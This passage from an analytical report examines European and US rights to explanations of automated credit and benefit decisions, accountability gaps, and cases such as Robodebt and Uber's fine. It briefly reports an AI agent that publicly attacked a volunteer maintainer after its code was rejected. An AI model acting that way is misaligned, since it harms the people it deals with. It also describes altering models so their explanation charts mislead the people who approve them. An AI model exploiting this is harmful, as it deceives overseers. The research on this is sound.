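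CK has a separate right under Article 15 to see the personal data the company holds about her and check that it is correct. For the applicant whose lender recorded 16 years at an address as five, this right is probably more useful than any explanation of the logic. The right also covers scores, so CK could ask for the real credit profile as well as the favourable one she received.

The judgment is less clear about how CK could check the explanation. The Austrian court had worried that a company could give false information. The Court replied that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference between the two results, but it did not give CK a general right to the materials she would need to verify that explanation.

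### Trade secrets and other limits

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell CK anything more. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied access to personal data where access would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that a country cannot decide this in advance for every case. A company that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

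This is much better than letting the company judge its own claim. The authority or court could examine other people's scores, as the expert proposed, without revealing them to CK. But she might still have to trust its conclusion, and she can get this review only by starting a dispute, which few people would do over a 10-euro phone contract.

The clearest limit on these rights is the word "solely". If a loan officer really considers the application and makes their own decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the lender has a strong argument that it owes no explanation of the logic under Article 15(1)(h). A lender could try to avoid both provisions by having an officer click "confirm". The reasoning in the SCHUFA case makes this harder, although that case concerned a score from an outside agency.

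Override rates are one way to test how much the officer contributes. In the earlier example, officers who saw only the model's recommendation overruled 4 of its 44 refusals in group B and followed the other 40, about 91%. This suggests they relied heavily on the score, but they may have studied each file and agreed. To help tell which, an auditor could look at how long officers spent on each case and whether they ever asked for more information.

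The right also concerns one person's own data. It does not entitle the refused applicant to the approval rates for groups A and B, or require the lender to show that the postcode penalty was lawful.

### Two newer European rights

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 removes the problem with "solely" for many loans. Article 18(8) applies when the lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer made the final decision. The consumer can then ask for a clear explanation of the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, express their view, and request a review.

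The directive also provides a test for the reasons themselves. As Górski notes, Article 18(3) requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and only what is necessary and proportionate. Income clearly qualifies, but a flagged postcode describes other people in the area at least as much as the applicant, so the lender would have to argue that it counts as an economic circumstance. This supports Górski's case for justification, because an applicant who knows about both provisions can ask which part of Article 18(3) permits the penalty.

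Article 86 of the AI Act gives people another right, to have a deployer explain what role an AI system played in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions the deployer makes using the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

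Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. That seems correct for an ordinary consumer loan, but too broad as a general rule. The Consumer Credit Directive doesn't cover mortgages, and if a loan officer uses a high-risk score but genuinely decides a mortgage application, the GDPR's right may not apply either. Article 86 could fill that gap, as it could for a self-employed person borrowing for their business.

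It is hard to say when Article 86 applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing the technical standards. By then, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

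Neither timeline lists a new date for Article 86. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, the amendment changes only the dates it specifically addresses. The right therefore seems to have applied since August 2026. But it depends on a category of systems whose main rules do not yet apply, so a deployer could argue that it has no effect until December 2027. Someone refused a loan today would do better to rely on one of the other two rights where possible.

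| Right | Decisions covered | Main exclusions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions in which a person plays a real part | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer loans where automated processing helps to assess creditworthiness | Mortgages, business loans and most loans above 100,000 euros | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
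| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with similar effects that use most high-risk systems in Annex III | Critical infrastructure systems, and cases where other EU law already gives the right | Apparently 2 August 2026, but the main rules for these systems start on 2 December 2027 |

### Matching explanation methods to the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten common explanation methods against three sets of duties in the EU AI Act. Developers must document how a high-risk system works (Article 11) and give deployers the information they need to interpret and oversee it (Articles 13 and 14). Deployers must explain decisions to the people affected (Article 86).

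A legal expert on the team translated each duty into properties that an explanation should have. For Article 86, an explanation should include every input that matters and no others, stay stable when the case changes slightly, and be short. Resistance to deliberate manipulation counts half as much as stability. The team then rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property, based on earlier research. They started with ratings suggested by ChatGPT and changed all of them.

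For Article 86, SHAP's score works out as follows:

Faithfulness: (5 + 5) / 10 = 1.0

Robustness: (4 + 0.5 × 4) / (1.5 × 5) = 0.8

Brevity: 3 / 5 = 0.6

Overall: (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8

SHAP scored highest, followed by Anchors with 0.68, a counterfactual method called DiCE with 0.67, and LIME with 0.40. SHAP also came first for the other two sets of duties. Sovrano and colleagues found that the rankings stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not test what would happen if the 1-to-5 ratings were wrong.

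The scores may help a developer choose between methods, but they are a weak guide to whether a particular explanation is lawful, and the team stresses that they do not prove compliance. The lender's three possible baselines for the refused applicant all produce exact SHAP shares, so all three explanations would score 0.8, even though one gives the postcode a share of zero. A method with none of the required properties would still score 0.2, because the scale starts at 1.

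The study also counts an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes a discriminatory model. This definition is sensible, but it means we can't use a high faithfulness score to judge whether the decision was lawful.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues examined areas of law besides the AI Act, including company directors' duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties, and found that existing methods did not fully meet the needs of any of them. The need for correct explanations and for a measure of their uncertainty was especially poorly met. A lender therefore cannot assume that an explanation designed for a safety regulator will also be adequate for a customer who was refused a loan.

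### Credit refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must either state the specific "principal reasons" in its notice or tell the applicant how to request them. Unlike the GDPR, the Act treats decisions by people and by machines the same way. But it covers only credit, so it does not help a job applicant rejected by a model.

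A lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on Regulation B states that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. To choose the reasons, the lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

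These are rules about baselines, and they restrict the lender more than SHAP does. Suppose the invented lender operated in the United States. Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant lost the most points on postcode (24). Now suppose that people who only just passed earn 2,900 euros on average, have lived at their address for six years and have a flagged postcode in 30% of cases. Their average score is 58 + 12 − 9 = 61, and the applicant's differences from it are:

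- income: 60 − 58 = +2
- years at address: 10 − 12 = −2
- postcode: −30 − (−9) = −21

Both methods make the postcode the main reason. A comparison with approved applicants in the same postcode hides the penalty, and the lender could not easily defend it. This is similar to the common industry standard that Hinns and colleagues recommend for counterfactuals.

The commentary works best for simple scoring systems, which assign points to each factor separately. With a complex model, the lender must first decide how to divide the output among the inputs, which gives it back much of its freedom to choose.

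The notice can also be very brief. According to the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant had not lived at their address long enough. Our applicant might receive a notice that lists only "postcode" and "income".

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) criticise this approach in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, pointing out that principal reasons and counterfactuals both highlight a few factors and withhold the rest. Someone therefore has to decide which factors are most relevant, using assumptions that the applicant never sees. Some of these assumptions also make recourse advice fail, such as the assumption that the model will not change. Another assumption is that statistics alone can show how a thousand dollars of income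 compares with a year of residence.

They also argue that choosing which reasons to disclose gives lenders considerable power. To pick the most helpful reasons, a lender would have to know a lot about an applicant's life, such as whether they could move house or work more hours. Collecting that information would intrude on the applicant's privacy, and guessing would mean deciding for them what they ought to change. Disclosing every factor would reduce this power but also reveal more of the model, which lenders usually want to keep secret.

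### What different letters would achieve

The duties in Europe and the United States overlap, but a letter that satisfies one may fail the other. Here is roughly how five letters from the lender would fare:

| Letter to the refused applicant | American notice of specific reasons | European explanation of the logic | Shows that the postcode penalty is permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our pass mark" | No | No | No |
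| A complex model's code, without comment | Probably not | No | No |
| "Principal reasons: postcode, income" | Yes | Probably not | No |
| The data used, how each item affected the score, and which changes would have led to approval | Yes | Probably | No |
| The same, with evidence about defaults and less harmful alternatives | Yes | Probably | Possibly |

Only the last letter offers what Górski would call a justification, and none of the rights to an explanation clearly requires one. The lender would normally have to produce such evidence only if someone claimed that the penalty was discriminatory. Much of the value of the other letters therefore depends on whether the applicant, or someone acting for them, can make that claim.

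### Federal guidance on complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. It added that a lender could not use its own lack of understanding as a defence. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

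The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). It said it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. A reasonable argument for this is that guidance can in effect create new duties without the public consultation that a formal rule requires.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, so a lender that uses a complex model must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. But lenders no longer have a current agency statement that complexity is no excuse, and refused applicants can no longer cite one.

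### The end of federal disparate-impact enforcement

A bigger change followed in 2026. Since the 1970s, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed it. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, describes three main changes, which took effect on 21 July:

- The regulation now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.
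- The ban on discouraging people from applying for credit is narrower.
- Lenders face new restrictions on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as it had proposed it.

The CFPB's main reason for the rule is the wording of the Act. WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* reports the agency's view that some other anti-discrimination laws provide for disparate-impact claims, but this one does not. The agency also noted that the Supreme Court has never held that such claims are available under every anti-discrimination law, according to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. The rule follows an April 2025 order in which the president told agencies to stop using disparate impact and argued that the theory pushes businesses to consider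 race to avoid being sued.

Critics reply that the agency has reversed a settled interpretation. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents people suing over the rule, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently accepted disparate impact under the Act for 50 years. The 1977 version of Regulation B stated that, according to the Act's legislative history, Congress had intended an effects test. This is fairly strong evidence of what regulators believed soon after Congress passed the Act, but a court that looks mainly at the Act's wording may give it little weight. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

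On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts asked a federal court there to overturn the changes. It was the second lawsuit against the new rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. In a press release from the plaintiffs' side, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) argues that the old rule banned only practices that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. If so, a lender with good evidence to justify its postcode penalty faced little legal risk under the old rule.

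Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. People can still bring such claims themselves under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted them in 2015. That law covers home loans but not car loans.

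### When the reasons remain but the claim disappears

An American version of the lender could send the same refusal notice before and after July 2026, with "postcode" as the main reason, but how much the applicant or a regulator can do with that notice has changed.

Under the effects test, an investigator who saw "postcode" in many refusal notices could have counted approvals by group and found the lender's adverse impact ratio of 0.74. The lender would then have had to defend the postcode penalty with evidence about defaults. Even if it succeeded, the investigator could have looked for an alternative, such as records of missed payments. If those predicted defaults equally well and raised the ratio to 0.90, the lender would have found it hard to explain why it kept using postcodes.

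Under the new rule, the agency will not begin that inquiry. To win under the Act as the agency now reads it, someone would have to show that the lender intended to treat group B worse. The notice is poor evidence of that, because a lender may use postcodes without thinking about ethnicity. The explanation can therefore be true, specific and easy to understand, and still have no consequences for the lender.

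Applicants can still use the notices to find mistakes in the lender's records or to see what to improve. A notice showing that a lender had directly counted someone's sex or race against them would still be strong evidence of unlawful discrimination. Someone who thinks the law should prohibit only intentional discrimination might reasonably conclude that the notices now do everything they should. The loss is greatest for discrimination caused by proxies, which is also the kind that individual explanations are worst at exposing.

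The rule may also lead fewer lenders to calculate approval ratios, which they did partly because a bad ratio could lead to a lawsuit. Fewer people would then discover that an ordinary-looking reason for denying loans mainly affects one group. It is too early to tell how many lenders have stopped calculating the ratios.

Even if a court strikes down the rule, a lender might avoid liability for decisions it made while the rule was in force. The Act protects lenders that follow the agency's rules in good faith, including rules that a court later strikes down.

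### State laws

For now, the consequences of a reason such as "postcode" depend heavily on where the applicant lives. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature has passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing. A national lender may therefore have to keep testing for disparate impact, whatever the federal agencies do.

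In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to block one of these state rules, New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

The lender's possible fixes show that this argument has some merit but is not decisive. Lowering the pass mark only for group B would treat applicants differently because of their ethnicity, which is the kind of choice the association objects to. Replacing the postcode with records of missed payments would apply the same formula to everyone. But the lender would have chosen that formula partly for its effect on the two groups, and the association could call that race-conscious too. If the courts agreed, a state could still require lenders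 to measure the gap between groups, but it would have much less power to make them close it.

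## Finding out who must answer for a wrong or unfair decision

Even where the law forbids the postcode penalty, the refused applicant needs someone who must answer for it. Suppose the invented lender bought its model from a software company, and the applicant complains that the penalty disadvantages group B. The complaint reaches the loan officer, who can do the least about it:

| | Knows why the penalty exists | Can remove it | Hears from refused applicants |
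|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | No | No | Yes |
| Lender's credit manager | Partly | Only by persuading the vendor or replacing the model | Rarely |
| Vendor's developers | Yes | Yes | No |

The officer, the manager and the developers can each truthfully refer the applicant to someone else. The officer followed the score, the manager bought a product that the vendor had tested, and the developers can say that the lender chose the pass mark. SCHUFA made this kind of argument when it said that its customers made the decisions.

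Even if one of them accepts responsibility, no one may be able to hold the lender to account. Perhaps no regulator has the power to demand its data, or the lender has deleted the record of which model version it used. Or the postcode penalty may save the lender 500,000 euros a year in defaults, far more than the largest possible fine of 50,000 euros.

### Interviews about missing accountability

To find out when nobody can be held to account, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, combined 15 research papers with 27 interviews from an earlier project. Thirteen of the interviewees had technical jobs, seven were legal experts, and seven worked on the social side of AI. The team sorted what it found into nine categories:

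- **Actor network dynamics:** so many teams and companies share the work that nobody can single out one of them.
- **Sanction incapacity:** the supposed culprit is something like an algorithm, which no court can fine or jail.
- **Regulatory gap:** the rules are unclear, or the people building the system have never heard of them.
- **Systemic ambiguity:** nobody can tell how the system reached a result, or trace it to a person or a data source.
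- **Moral incapacity:** the system can't understand punishment or learn from it.
- **Temporal rationalization:** the system works too fast for people to oversee, or knowledge of it disappears as staff leave and the model changes.
- **Accountability displacement:** people pass the blame on, defer to the system, or give formal responsibility to someone with no authority.
- **Ideological rationalization:** companies describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern.
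- **Economic-driven prioritization:** speed and profit come first.

Explaining the model would mainly help with systemic ambiguity. The opacity of AI systems was the most common theme in the research papers, with 54 of the 315 coded passages. In the interviews it accounted for only 16 of 248, compared with 38 about unclear or conflicting rules and 47 about responsibility divided within or between organisations. These counts reflect what people talked about, not how common each problem is, but they suggest that practitioners have many concerns that no explanation method could fix.

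Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements accountability is impossible "regardless of effort", by which they mean as long as the arrangement stays the same. For example, the lender could change it by naming one manager who answers for the model and requiring the vendor, by contract, to make changes. The only thing no reform can change is that a machine can't bear punishment, but a law can make a person or company liable instead, whether or not they were at fault.

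The team also applied its categories to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library, after the agent's proposed code was rejected. For over a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The agent posted an apology, then kept submitting code to other projects. People could read an account of what had happened, but they had nobody to question about it.

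### How blame moves

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations can shift blame away from the companies that design a system. We often blame people for acting on bad reasons, so a system that gives reasons may start to look like something we can blame. In earlier research, people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges.

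Explanations can also shift blame to the person affected. A letter telling an applicant that an income of 4,000 euros a month would have been enough makes the refusal look like a result of their earnings. It gives the applicant a sense of control, although they did not choose the formula and can't change it. A company that benefits from this impression can encourage it, for example by writing "your income was too low" instead of "we decided to deduct 30 points for your postcode".

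The argument is plausible, but Lima and colleagues did not run an experiment, and they don't claim that explanations alone determine whom people blame. A lender could test this fairly cheaply by showing volunteers two versions of its refusal letter and asking who was responsible for the refusal.

Employees who use an automated system can also be blamed when it fails, even if they had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the blame they take protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where attention centred on the pilots' errors even though the automation had made the situation harder for them to understand.

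*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies on human oversight. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people often can't do. The policies can also make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the agency can present the human reviewer as a safeguard. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would instead require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

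A loan officer who has to confirm 120 scores in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. An attribution for each score gives the officer more to read in that time and makes it easier for the lender to say later that the officer had all the information. Nguyen and colleagues call formal responsibility without the authority to intervene "nominal responsibility".

### Explanations as paperwork

An organisation can also use explanations to satisfy its own managers. Huang and Hooker, an actuarial researcher and a statistician, describe this problem in a Wharton School article on insurance pricing. Insurers often present their models with partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one input, such as a driver's age. If the line for age is flat, the board may conclude that the model treats young and old drivers alike.

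Some charts used to explain insurance models are partly based on unrealistic customers, such as a very young driver with decades of experience. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Interpretability* (2025), Xin, Hooker and Huang showed that someone can alter a model so that its chart looks neutral while its predictions for real policyholders hardly change. Huang and Hooker call the result "interpretability arbitrage". The people who approve the model are satisfied with the explanations, while customers get nearly the same decisions as before.

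The research shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show that insurers do it. Even if nobody tampers with the model, a board can mislead itself by studying the charts and never looking at the prices. Huang and Hooker recommend checking the model's outputs for real groups of customers and employing people who know enough to challenge the charts.

An auditor could also ask the lender which decisions it has changed because of an explanation report. If the lender has produced 24 monthly reports and changed nothing, the model may be excellent, but more likely nobody uses the reports. Lima and colleagues warn of a similar problem with explanations given outside the company, which firms may offer voluntarily to make regulation seem unnecessary.

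### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It often made them repay a whole year's benefits over a small error, such as a missing signature. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which claims to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality, and the staff who checked high-scoring claims were not told why the scores were high.

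Parents learned even less. Many received repayment demands that didn't say what they had done wrong, and some who later asked for their files got pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Going to court rarely helped, because until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted that a small error could cost parents the full amount.

People who could obtain or demand documents uncovered the truth. A lawyer noticed that many clients of one childminding agency had the same problem. The National Ombudsman investigated and recommended compensation in 2017, but the tax office did not pay it. Journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions and eventually obtained a 2017 memo in which the tax office's own legal adviser concluded that the office was in the wrong.

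A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The government also promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent recognised as a victim. The data protection authority found that the office had used nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way and fined it 2.75 million euros, which one part of the state paid to another. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation.

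An explanation of the risk scores might have alerted staff to the use of nationality. But the model only helped select claims. The harsh repayment rule and the officials who ignored the memo caused much of the harm, and no explanation of the model would have covered either.

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used arithmetic simple enough to explain in a letter. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and assumed they had earned that average every fortnight. If the average was higher than the income they had reported while receiving benefits, the government claimed money back.

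This fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. The yearly total is 26,000 dollars, so the average is 1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150, the false debt is:

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 5,525 dollars

The letters told people that their reported income didn't match tax records and asked them to confirm or correct it. They didn't clearly explain how averaging would affect someone with irregular work. People had to find old payslips to disprove the debt, and the early letters left out the number of the dedicated helpline.

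Some people won appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members ruled from 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings, so the cases never reached the level at which the tribunal published its decisions. The government kept sending the same letters to everyone else. Lawyers in the social services department had already warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful.

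The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, with help from a legal aid organisation, took her case to the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. A class action covering about 433,000 people followed, and the government refunded more than 700 million dollars and paid 112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million.

A Royal Commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In 2024 the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times. The internal legal advice mattered most because it showed officials had reason to doubt the scheme before it began.

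### The fine on Uber

From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software suspended European drivers it suspected of fraud, for example because they had taken long detours. The software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's official summary of the case, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked.

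The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had suspended drivers without any human involvement and had not told them enough about these decisions. It fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in a decision dated 17 August 2026. Neither the authority nor Uber had published the full text of the decision by 21 August, when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) appeared.

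A Swiss association, PersonalData.IO, helped French drivers request data about the decisions that affected them, which eventually led to the investigation, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The French regulator then received a complaint in 2020 from a human rights organisation on behalf of more than 170 of the drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority led the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

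Uber has appealed, and there was no final ruling as of October 2026. It calls the fine disproportionate and says only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It also denies that it ever automated a permanent removal, so a court may have to decide what happened. The authority accepts that the violations have stopped, and Uber says its policies now include human review and a way to dispute a suspension.

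The authority fined Uber a little under half the legal maximum, which was 4% of its worldwide turnover, or about 1.78 billion euros. How much Uber will pay is uncertain. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis in which close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or were under challenge. The fine does not compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

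An earlier case shows why human review needs checking. Uber deactivated the accounts of a group of drivers, accusing them of fraud, without speaking to any of them. It later claimed that a team in Kraków had investigated every case, according to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found no evidence that the team's review was much more than a "purely symbolic act", and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. Uber did not fully comply for two of the drivers, and a court later held it liable for penalties. The drivers' union, ADCU, put these at 584,000 euros in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

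### What produced a remedy

In all three cases, the remedy depended on records that the organisation had not volunteered, on many people with the same complaint, and on an outside body that could impose consequences. One driver's suspension might have been an honest mistake, but more than 170 complaints suggested a systemic problem. The remedies also took years. The Dutch government fell more than three years after the Ombudsman's report, Robodebt continued for over two years after the first tribunal rulings, and the French drivers waited about six years for a decision that is still under appeal.

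Explanations of how a model weighed its inputs played little part in these cases, but explaining decisions still matters. One honest sentence about averaging would have let many Australians see why their debt was false. In the Uber case, drivers used their right to information to gather evidence, and Uber's failure to inform them was one of the violations.

The three cases also probably make remedies look more common than they are, because cases where nobody kept the records or managed to obtain them don't become scandals that researchers can study.

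### Are explanations needed at all?

Some researchers think regulators should test what a system does and worry much less about explaining it. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations of black-box models give doctors a false sense of understanding, because the explanations may not give the real reasons for a prediction. Doctors already prescribe drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on whether a medical system is safe and effective, using evidence such as clinical trials.

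Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes several versions of this view. London argues that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm patients because their illnesses may go undiagnosed. Krishnan argues that preventing discrimination doesn't require explanations, because anyone with data on outcomes can find a bias and there are ways to reduce it without understanding the model.

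Buijsman replies that accurate models don't guarantee good decisions, because people have to use them. In one study of 181 recruiters, those with a more accurate AI system made worse choices than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. Buijsman also argues that organisations improve by having to account for their mistakes, and that they need to know why a decision went wrong to know what to change.

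The point about accuracy is sound, but it doesn't follow that explanations would help. In several of the experiments on biased models, explanations made people's decisions less fair. Buijsman accepts that current explanations are often inadequate, and proposes using AI to support people in ways that leave them able to explain the final decision themselves. For example, a lender could use a model to check an applicant's documents for inconsistencies, while a loan officer makes the decision based on income and repayment history. The officer could then give reasons for the decision without having to explain the model.

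Krishnan seems largely right about discrimination between groups, as the lender's approval ratio showed. Outcome tests are much less useful to an individual applicant. If a test shows that 10% of the lender's 280 refusals were wrong, the lender knows that it owes about 28 people a loan, but not which 28. To find them, it needs to give applicants a real chance to contest their refusals.

### What audits, logs and appeals add

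Audits can supply the group comparisons that individual explanations leave out. In July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, which compare each group with the one selected most often.

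The law has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a terrible ratio and keep using the tool. An auditor may also pool data from several employers, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose an employer selects 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.5. The other employers in the pool select 450 of 900 women and 450 of 900 men. The published ratio would be:

(480 / 1,000) / (510 / 1,000) = 0.94

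*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

Enforcement has also been weak. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. A system that relies on complaints works badly when candidates don't know that software rejected them.

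Logs let someone reconstruct a decision later. For the refused applicant, the lender should keep the data it used, the model version and pass mark, the explanation it sent and the baseline behind it, and a record of what the loan officer did. Without the pass mark, for instance, nobody could tell whether an applicant who scored 62 was correctly refused because the pass mark was 65 or wrongly refused because it was 60.

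The organisation under suspicion usually keeps the logs, though, and may not keep them for long. The EU's AI Act will require most deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months would have been far too short for the Uber drivers. Logs also contain only what someone chose to record, so they may show that an officer clicked "confirm" but not whether the officer had read the file.

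Appeal bodies can reverse a decision, which audits and logs cannot do. But the Australian tribunal corrected individual debts without stopping the scheme, and for years the Dutch courts applied the same harsh rule as the tax office. An appeal body is more useful if it publishes its rulings and can order an organisation to recheck similar cases. If it finds that the lender misread one applicant's new lease as a new address, the lender should have to look for everyone else who renewed a lease.

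The lender can test its own arrangements before anyone complains. An auditor picks ten refusals from two years ago and gives the lender a week to reproduce each score, find the letter it sent, and name who could have reversed the decision and who can change the formula. The auditor then asks those people when they last reversed a decision or changed the formula. If the person named as able to change the formula needs the vendor's permission, either the lender has named the wrong person or its contract should have given that person the authority.

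## The failure modes and a test for each

A lender could reproduce all ten decisions, name the right people and still send refusal letters that are untrue or that nobody understands. The table lists 20 ways explanations can fail to make decisions fair or organisations accountable, grouped by the six conditions: the explanation must be true, be relevant to the question and reach the right person; that person must understand it and be able to act on it; and failure to act must have consequences.

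The last column gives the kind of evidence for each failure. "Experiments" includes simulations, "deployment" means someone has documented the failure in a real system, and "argued" means the case rests on reasoning or invented examples.

| Condition | Failure | Sign | Test | Who can fix it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Misleading attribution: an input's share doesn't show what changing it would do | Another method, or a second run, gives different reasons | Change the input and run the model again | Developer | Proved for flexible models; experiments |
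| True | Convenient choice: the deployer picks the baseline or counterfactual that suits it | No explanation ever mentions a suspected proxy | Recalculate with other baselines; request counterfactuals that change the proxy | Deployer, or a regulator that sets a standard | Experiments |
| True | Unequal quality: explanations match the model less well for some groups | The developer reports one fidelity figure for everyone | Calculate fidelity for each group | Developer | Experiments |
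| True | Missing reason: a language model's rationale omits a factor that changed the decision | Nearly identical applications get opposite decisions and arguments | Submit pairs that differ in one attribute and read both rationales | Developer; deployer, by changing the prompt or model | Experiments |
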